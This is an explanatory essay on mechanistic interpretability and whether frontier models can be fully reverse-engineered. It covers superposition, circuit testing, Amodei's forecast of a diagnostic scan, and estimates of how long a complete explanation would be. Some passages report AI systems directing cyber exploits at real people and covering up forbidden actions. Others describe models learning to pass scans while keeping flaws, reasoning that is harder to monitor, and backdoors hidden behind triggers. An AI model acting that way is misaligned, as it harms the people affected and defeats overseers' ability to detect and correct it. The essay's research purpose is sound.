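# Can frontier AI models be fully reverse-engineered in time?

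## What full reverse engineering would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to find the internal parts of a trained neural network and the causal role of each, in order to explain how the network produces its outputs. Its most ambitious aim is full reverse engineering, which means explaining nearly everything a model computes in terms people can check. Nobody has done this for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, usually with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Researchers disagree about whether it is possible, and some who think it is doubt that it will happen soon enough to be useful.

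### From text to activations

Most large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A transformer computes with numbers, so it converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time.

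A layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information only from the vectors at earlier positions in the text. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the text and runs again to produce another.

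A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they differ from input to input. Its parameters, or weights, are the multipliers that determine how each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and they stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is a single unit of the network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation at that position in the text.

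Anyone who has the model's files can print all of these numbers. But we don't know what any of them mean, as Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025. This is a result of how developers make such models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets its user tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. No programmer wrote the corresponding part of a language model. During training, a computer runs the model on a piece of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people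 therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, whether or not a person could follow it.

The mechanisms that a full explanation must include can be quite unlike human methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method built from Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

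### Features and superposition

Reverse engineering can start with recording what activates each neuron, which works for some neurons. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and a list of those things does not describe the neuron's function.

Researchers have therefore looked for a better unit, the feature. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people use the word both for the property (the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge) and for the internal pattern that represents it. That pattern is often a direction in activation space, where each coordinate is one activation. If each feature i has a strength fᵢ and a direction wᵢ, the activation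 vector is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …, with one term per feature.

A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A case small enough to work through by hand comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Take a layer of two neurons, whose activations may be negative in this simplified setting, and three features with strengths of zero or more. Place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

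- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by multiplying the activation vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for feature 1 is correctly 1, but features 2 and 3, which are absent, each have a reading of −0.5. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU sets them to 0 here because they are negative, but this correction fails when several features are active together.

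| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1, at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Only 2, at strength 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 at strength 1, 2 at strength 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three, at strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

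In the fourth row, feature 2 is present at half strength, but the readout misses it. In the last row, the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading them could distinguish the two inputs.

How well the arrangement works depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each of the three is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. About 2.9 percent of inputs contain exactly one feature, which the layer handles perfectly, and only about 0.03 percent contain two or more. If each were active half the time, half of all inputs would contain two or more. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and observed this trade-off. When a network had two dimensions to store five features that were always present and varied in importance, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped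 the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active only 5 percent of the time, a network stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute how far superposition explains what they see in large models.

The table also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, so neither represents a single feature. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues note that if two features at right angles are turned by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Either way, someone who wants to understand the layer has to find the feature directions first, and in a real model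 neither the directions nor their number is known in advance. The most widely used tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### Circuits, and how to test them

Features alone give researchers only a vocabulary for describing a model. To explain a behaviour, they look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry it out. Amodei describes a car detector in an image model that combines signals from detectors for wheels lower in the picture with other visual evidence.

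Plausible explanations of a circuit are easy to produce, so researchers test them by changing the model's internals and watching the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain one such test, activation patching, with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere.

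Ablation is a blunter intervention. The experimenter removes a component, or replaces its activation by a fixed or average value, and sees what changes. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit gives a measure of faithfulness, that is, of how closely the explanation matches what the model really computes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as a ratio:

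faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a score for the behaviour, such as the probability of the right token; M is the whole model; C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated; and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. A second measure, completeness, comes from ablating only the circuit. It should be 0, because a model without the parts responsible for the behaviour should no longer show it.

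*Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a simpler ratio of probabilities, reports a circuit of just 11 neurons for predicting the word "eat" in one sentence. With every other neuron set to zero, the model kept 95 percent of its original probability for the word. With only those 11 set to zero, it kept 20 percent, so the circuit is nearly sufficient but something outside it also contributes. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the same 95 percent. These are good results for a model built as a testbed, but each covers a single prompt, and explaining the whole model is a different job. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference a central issue in moving from single examples to the whole model, because overlapping features also affect the connections between layers.

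Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. Methods that work in this order are bottom-up, since they build from small components towards an account of behaviour. Top-down methods start from a behaviour or concept, such as dishonesty, and find the activation pattern that goes with it, without explaining the network's parts.

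### Three goals

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives the most direct statement of the ambitious goal, which is to "fully understand how neural networks work". He concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding and proposes measuring progress instead. One test replaces a model's activations with the values predicted from a feature's description and measures whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. By Gao's account, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones.

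A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is coherent. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about the model, the commenter argues, it is out of reach because a model contains far more detail than a human can hold in mind. Letting the person take as long as they like and look up only what each question requires doesn't solve the problem, because they must also show that no structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, which again takes all the detail. If a strong argument short of proof is enough, the commenter sees little difference left between the ambitious programme and its more modest rivals. The first objection is weaker than it seems, since engineers routinely check large programs in pieces without any one of them holding the whole program in mind. The second, about structure elsewhere in the model, is harder to answer because it concerns whatever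 remains unexplained.

That remainder is why researchers want a full explanation. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) hoped to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover every input, including ones no tester has tried. With a complete set of features, researchers could go through them one by one. Nanda describes the same hope as confidence that a model is not deceptive because too little is left unexplained to contain the deception, but he no longer expects to reach that level of understanding.

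A diagnostic scan is a less demanding goal than full reverse engineering. It would inspect a model's internals and reliably find most of its serious problems, without necessarily explaining everything. Amodei, who would bet strongly that such a scan will arrive within five to ten years, describes a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of issues, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. A scan should be judged by how many real problems it misses and how many false alarms it raises. It could do well on both measures while most of the model remained unexplained, as long as serious problems left detectable signs in the part it covered. Elsewhere in his essay, Amodei blurs the two goals by describing an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, though medical MRIs are useful without fully revealing the inner workings of a patient.

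The most modest goal is partial but useful insight. Nanda's team adopted it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where progress is measurable. For example, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team had investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself, and concluded that it was merely confused. Such work can settle a question about a single incident but offers no assurance about future ones.

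Because the goals differ, different evidence bears on them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from finding that some property can be decoded from activations to giving an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Full reverse engineering needs the top grade for nearly everything in the model. A monitor that catches harmful requests may need only a reliable reading of one property, and its success is little evidence of whether the rest of the model can ever be reverse-engineered.

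### Possible, and possible in time

Gao allows that full understanding might not be possible. Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, likewise writes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain. He treats timing as a separate question, and believes the tools will be ready before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

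The two questions call for different arguments. If the commenter is right that a model holds more detail than people can ever check, more researchers and more time will not make the ambitious goal achievable. If the methods are sound but need a decade of work, the outcome depends on how many people do it, how much of it AI systems can take over, and how fast the models advance. One supporter in the discussion of Gao's post thinks research should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour as well. That is a reasonable standard for basic science, but it is little help to anyone who has to decide next spring whether to release a model.

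Frontier models also keep changing. An explanation of last year's model helps with this year's only to the extent that the two share features and circuits. Olah thinks they probably share some, and finds many features that recur across image models. Researchers will have to work out whatever isn't shared from scratch for each new generation.

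## The forecast of a diagnostic scan within a few years

Amodei made the best-known forecast of a diagnostic scan in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025. His company does this research and also builds frontier models.

Amodei's essay contains a bet and a goal, with different dates. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current trajectory, will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei gives no probability for that. It isn't obvious how the two fit together, because reliably detecting most problems sounds much like the scan itself, and the goal falls about three years before the earliest date in the bet. Perhaps he thinks 2027's models will be easier to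 diagnose than the very advanced ones he has in mind for the 2030s, or perhaps the company set itself a hard target. The headline of Gülen's report *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025) exaggerated the goal, although the article described it correctly.

The scan would look for tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. It would also map the overall strengths and weaknesses of the model's thinking. Amodei imagines developers using it as doctors use an MRI. They would scan the model, train it further to correct any problems, and scan it again to see whether the training worked.

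In a footnote he adds that developers should treat the scan like a hidden exam, a precaution doctors don't need to take. A model trained directly to produce clean scans could learn to do so while still having the problems the scan is meant to detect, and the scan would no longer be independent evidence. Even without such training, a little information leaks each time developers adjust the training in response to a scan, so they can scan and treat a model only so many times before the scan becomes less trustworthy.

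### The advances behind the bet

Amodei extrapolates from about a decade of research, in which progress was fastest at the end. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image models that stood for recognisable things. Anthropic turned to language models in 2021 and soon found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, but most neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated concepts. That blocked progress until sparse autoencoders began to yield cleaner features, including one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic later found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to interpret them. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected what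 the model wrote.

The newest results in the essay concern circuits. In one, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads the model to answer "Austin". Anthropic had found only a few circuits, largely by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Still, Amodei points out that a year earlier his company could neither trace a model's reasoning this way nor identify millions of concepts inside it.

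He also describes a rehearsal for the scan, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, in some cases with help from interpretability tools. Nanda, who works for a competitor, told 80,000 Hours that a team with a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. The exercise is the most direct evidence in the essay because the teams had to detect a problem, not just describe a mechanism. But they knew the model had a flaw, and a scan must also give the right result for a model without one.

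### Why testing behaviour is not enough

Developers already look for dangerous tendencies by giving models tasks and reading the answers. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answers may be informative, but developers can't trust them if the model is deceptive. Jailbreaks are also hard to find by testing, because there are a huge number of possible tricks and testers discover one only by stumbling on it. Seeing the model's internals might let developers block them systematically.

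Amodei also hoped that interpretability would show whether the danger was real. In April 2025 he knew of experiments in which models deceived people after somewhat artificial training, but he knew of no evidence that models had naturally developed a general intent to deceive people to gain power. He thought interpretability was the most likely way to find such a "smoking gun".

Later developments have made a diagnostic scan more valuable, though no easier to build. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. It also warns that the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which monitors read for signs of trouble, may become less informative. Claude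 Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The race against powerful AI

Amodei feared the scan would come too late. He wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

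In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei explained why he expects such rapid progress. Since 2017 he has believed that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic factors, chiefly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale. He said models had advanced about as fast as he had expected, from smart high school student to smart college student, and were beginning to do professional work. He still thought the country of geniuses was only a few years away.

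If powerful AI came in 2026 or 2027 and the scan between 2030 and 2035, people would spend somewhere between three and nine years relying on systems they could not properly inspect. Amodei doesn't regard this as all or nothing, since every advance in interpretability improves the odds. He makes three proposals for narrowing the gap:

- **More researchers.** He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and invites academics, especially neuroscientists, to join in, since much of the work needs little computing power. He also warns competitors that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.
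- **Disclosure rules.** He opposes a legal duty to scan models, because the practice is so immature that nobody knows what a law should ask for. Governments should instead make companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.
- **Export controls.** He wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. With a lead of one or two years, democracies could spend part of it on getting interpretability into better shape before they built the most powerful systems. Without a lead, he expects both countries to arrive together, and neither to dare slow down.

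Democracies could use a full two-year lead to wait and still fall about a year short, even at the most favourable end of Amodei's dates. The actual lead is also shorter than he hoped. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, from April 2026, credits chip controls with giving the United States about ten times China's computing power, which it translates into a lead of about seven months in model capabilities. Amodei gives a similar figure in a November 2026 passage, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), where he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

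In 2025 Amodei doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down for safety, and likened the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, his own company, Anthropic, has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to work on security and safety. It will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Six weeks is a sacrifice when competitors are a few months apart, but interpretability researchers can't do years of work in that time.

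### From 30 million features to a working scan

Critics such as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the idea of understanding such complex systems from their parts. Even if one accepts that approach, the extrapolation has gaps, two of which Amodei acknowledges.

One is coverage. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would be at most 3 percent of them. Getting from 30 million to a billion takes about five doublings, which a young technology might achieve. But the billion is a guess, and larger models contain more.

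The count also assumes that researchers have identified the features correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from September 2026, describes how confidence in this faded during 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and reported different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might actually respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Amodei was therefore extrapolating from a trend that other researchers had already begun to doubt.

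He also concedes that a complete list of features and circuits would still leave the question "So what?". Nanda's interview with 80,000 Hours helps explain why. A model may have no single feature that means "I am lying to you now", because deception could emerge from many simple rules of thumb working together. Even an easy question sets off several processes at once. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, one process looks up the fact, but others may favour basketball because the word "Jordan" makes it likelier or because it is a common sport, and another keeps the answer in English. If deception is spread out like this, a scan that checks features one by one could miss it.

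Nanda also says it is hard to know whether a scan's result is right. A model that gives a false answer may be lying, mistaken or confused. To measure how often a scan for lies is correct, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model is lying. They can create some by planting flaws in a model, as Anthropic did, but a flaw that arises on its own in training may look different inside the model.

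A scan may still be possible. The 3 percent may include the features that matter most, and dangerous tendencies may leave simple traces. But we can't infer either from the growing number of features, so Amodei's bet depends on more than the trend he cites.

### Olah's hopes and Nanda's change of mind

In 2023 Olah, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, had hoped that the features would turn out to be organised, which would make it easier to cope with so many. Some form families whose members differ in only one or two variables. Line detectors in an image model can differ by angle, for example, and neurons that respond to a particular word in a particular language can differ by word and language. Someone who grasps the pattern doesn't need to study every member, just as they can understand a large database without reading every entry. Olah also wondered whether networks have larger structures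 comparable to the heart or the respiratory system. He had seen hints of them in image models, where similar neurons gather together, but thought that superposition was hiding any such structures in language models.

He set no date for any of this and warned that the plan had a significant chance of failing. If it did, AI systems might have to do the analysis, which troubled him because people would then depend on one AI to check the safety of another. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 commentary from Hyperdimensional, quotes him raising a more basic doubt, that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Amodei forecasts something less complete than Olah hopes for, but with far more confidence.

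Nanda once worked under Olah at Anthropic and shared the hope that researchers could understand everything important in a model. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He said models had proved too messy, and he saw no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees some people want. He used to think there was a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now thinks there is a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

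Two months before the interview, Nanda had published an article called "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI". The title contradicts Anthropic's goal for deception, one of the problems Amodei most wants to detect, but he and Amodei disagree less than it suggests. Nanda was arguing against people who expect interpretability to provide near certainty, which he thinks no method can provide. He thinks a moderately reliable detector of deception is possible and would be very useful. Amodei asks for a high probability of finding problems, not for proof that there are none. They differ over how high that probability can go, and only experiments that count missed problems and false alarms can settle that question.

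Unlike Nanda, some researchers have become more optimistic about interpretability. Hyperdimensional reports that Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, had grown pessimistic about it but announced in October 2026 that networks may be much easier to understand than people had thought, and that this understanding might come soon. Hyperdimensional adds that he may well be wrong.

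### What became of the 2027 goal

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly that it has met or dropped the 2027 goal. Its 2026 statements describe how it uses interpretability but give no figure for how many problems its methods catch.

In January, Amodei published another long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that researchers had made a great deal of progress in looking inside models (extracted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*).

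Anthropic's plans for the year were less ambitious than achieving reliable detection. In the 5 May version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company promised that by 1 October 2026 its assessments of Claude's behaviour would include findings from interpretability, and that it would check its methods on deliberately misaligned models. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents in which it describes its tests of a new model, included evidence from it. The company had also used misaligned models to test its arguments that Claude is safe, though less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals work best. Neither version of the roadmap mentions the 2027 goal.

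Anthropic has already judged its models safe enough to use, without waiting for a diagnostic scan. In a part of its roadmap dated 22 February 2026, the company states that its existing assessments and monitoring are enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is very low, though not negligible.

The biggest change was in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had long concentrated on full reverse engineering. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. Anthropic's new priorities are arguably closer to the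 2027 goal than the old ones, since they are about catching problems. But Amodei based his bet on progress in finding features and circuits, and Anthropic now puts less of its effort into that work.

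## How long a complete explanation would be

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned away from full reverse engineering. How far they were from finishing depends on what a complete explanation would have to contain and how long it would be. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to answer both questions in August 2023 in comments on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023).

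### What would count as finished

Greenblatt starts with some way of splitting the model, or its behaviour, into parts. Researchers should almost always be able to understand a randomly chosen part very well in isolation. They should then be able to combine what they know about the parts into an understanding of the whole, and use it to answer questions such as whether the model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

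The random choice matters because researchers usually publish the parts they managed to explain. Greenblatt called the published results extremely cherry-picked and said that, even so, models that ran on the explanations typically performed worse than much smaller models. He would have thought the field much closer to success if explanations of randomly chosen parts had performed tolerably, even if they had taken a huge amount of labour.

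Greenblatt calls an understanding "very good" if it accounts for 90 percent of the "bits of optimization" applied to the part. Training picks out one setting of the parameters from a vast number of possibilities, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Nobody can count these bits directly in a large model, so Greenblatt offers a rough equivalent. With 90 percent of the bits, people could build an AI that works as well as the original would have if it had been trained with only 90 percent of the computing power.

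This is much stricter than explaining 90 percent of a model's performance. Researchers measure performance by the loss, or average prediction error, which falls more and more slowly as computing power grows. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, a model with no working parts has a loss of 10, and loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a typical rate for language models. With 10 percent less computing power, the loss would be 2 × 0.9^−0.05, or about 2.01. The explanation therefore has to recover 7.99 of the 8 points between 10 and 2, or 99.9 percent. Greenblatt's guess is "well above 99%".

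In the same example, an explanation that recovered 99 percent would match a model trained with less than half the computing power, and one that recovered 95 percent would match a model trained with under 3 percent. Greenblatt also gives the example of curve detectors, which are neurons in an image model that respond to curved edges. Researchers' account of them explained about half the loss, which he thinks is probably well under 10 percent of the bits.

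### A hundred million words

Greenblatt guesses that explanations of all the parts could be up to 1,000 times shorter than the model, with both measured in bits, because they can rely on human concepts the reader already knows. For example, a note that a component recognises quotations from Shakespeare can be short because its reader knows who Shakespeare was, while the model has to store what it uses about him in its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 10 bits a word, Greenblatt calculates that the explanations would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

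These figures imply about one bit per parameter. A hundred million words at 10 bits each make a billion bits, and a thousand times that is a trillion bits, for a trillion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, which gives a longer explanation:

10¹² parameters × 16 bits ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 bits per word = 1.6 billion words

A parameter probably holds less than 16 bits of information, since models often work nearly as well when their parameters are rounded to 4 bits. The table also shows how long one person would take to read the result at 250 words a minute, working 2,000 hours a year.

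| Bits per parameter | Words | Pages | Hours of reading | Years of full-time reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 200,000 | 6,700 | 3 |
| 4 | 400 million | 800,000 | 27,000 | 13 |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 3.2 million | 107,000 | 53 |

The factor of 1,000 is the least certain number here. Greenblatt gives it as an upper limit, and if the real figure is 100, every entry in the last four columns would be ten times larger.

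Writing the explanation would be much harder than reading it. About fifty people could read the 1.6 billion words in a year, although each would know only a fiftieth of them. If a researcher could add 1,000 correct words every working day, which would be extremely fast for original research, the shortest version would take about 400 person-years to write and the longest about 6,400. Others would then have to check it. The estimate also covers only explaining the parts, not working out how they combine.

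### What compression leaves out

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability contains a contradiction, because researchers want a highly detailed description of a huge model that is also short enough for a person to grasp and ideally hold in short-term memory. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could explain the model, they say, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

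The argument works against an explanation as short as a paragraph, but Greenblatt's explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take up between 125 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. Nobody would have to hold it all in mind. It could have layers, with an overview at the top, then chapters on families of related features, and entries on single components at the bottom. Readers would go only as deep as their question required. Greenblatt allows for this, since he doesn't ask anyone to write out the overall understanding as long as people can query it.

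A short description of a model may not help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file compresses a document without making it easier to understand. An explanation has to compress the model in a way that helps people, which is possible only if networks learn algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that networks learn such algorithms the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they consider mechanistic interpretability intractable unless it holds.

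Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity is there to handle situations that no simple rule covers. Compressing the model to its main patterns loses these exceptions, which are often where the risks are. Organizing the explanation in layers doesn't help if the bottom layer also leaves the exceptions out.

The 90 percent criterion offers little protection against this. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a million, and the explanation misses it so badly that the loss on that input is 10 points too high. The average loss rises by 0.00001, a thousandth of the rise of about 0.01 that the criterion allowed in the earlier example. Greenblatt does require that the unexplained bits not be predictably more important than the rest, but checking this would require knowing a good deal about them.

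Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, works on rare model failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing would almost never expose the problem, but the failure would be common once 2032 came. His team has tested ways of estimating such small probabilities in transformers with one to four layers, including methods that use the models' internals.

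### Ruling out hidden structure

A layered explanation also answers part of a commenter's objection to Leo Gao's ambitious goal. A team could meet Greenblatt's criteria even though no member could hold all of the model's detail in mind.

The team would still have to address the commenter's point that hidden structure elsewhere in the model might overturn an answer. Charbel-Raphaël describes a model with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. If researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for text without the trigger, he expects they would find no feature for deception. In principle, cryptography could hide a behaviour so well that no practical inspection would find it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that this doesn't show such behaviour exists in trained networks, because training finds only learnable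 algorithms, and these are far from maximally cryptographic. That makes perfect concealment less of a worry, but the commenter is right that certainty would still require searching all of the model's ordinary structure.

### Proofs about small transformers

Researchers have measured how much work it takes to prove how well very small models perform. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention layer, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

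Here, a proof is a calculation on the model's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding of how the model works. But each extra number in the input list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and four numbers was the most that Gross and colleagues could feasibly check this way.

Understanding the model allows a shorter proof. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the more varied inputs that correspond to them. This let them skip checking most of the 17 million inputs. They shortened the proof again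 by grouping together small numbers, which the model gives little weight.

An explanation never fits the weights perfectly, so the proof also has to deal with the parts left unexplained. Gross and colleagues assumed that these parts took the values that would harm accuracy most, rather than ablating them as is usual. This assumption is a mathematical form of the commenter's demand about hidden structure. They also counted the unexplained dimensions, which are the free numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour completely.

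| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check simple inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, ignoring which quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The shorter proofs required more understanding of the model. The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, but knowing which quantities barely vary doubles the guarantee. Still, the guarantee fell by almost 30 points between the first proof and the third, because the explanation was only approximately true and the proof had to assume the worst case wherever the explanation was inexact.

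These gaps compound. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the model multiplies together. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but when they assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. In practice such errors behave like noise and mostly cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. Their models had only one layer, whereas frontier models have many.

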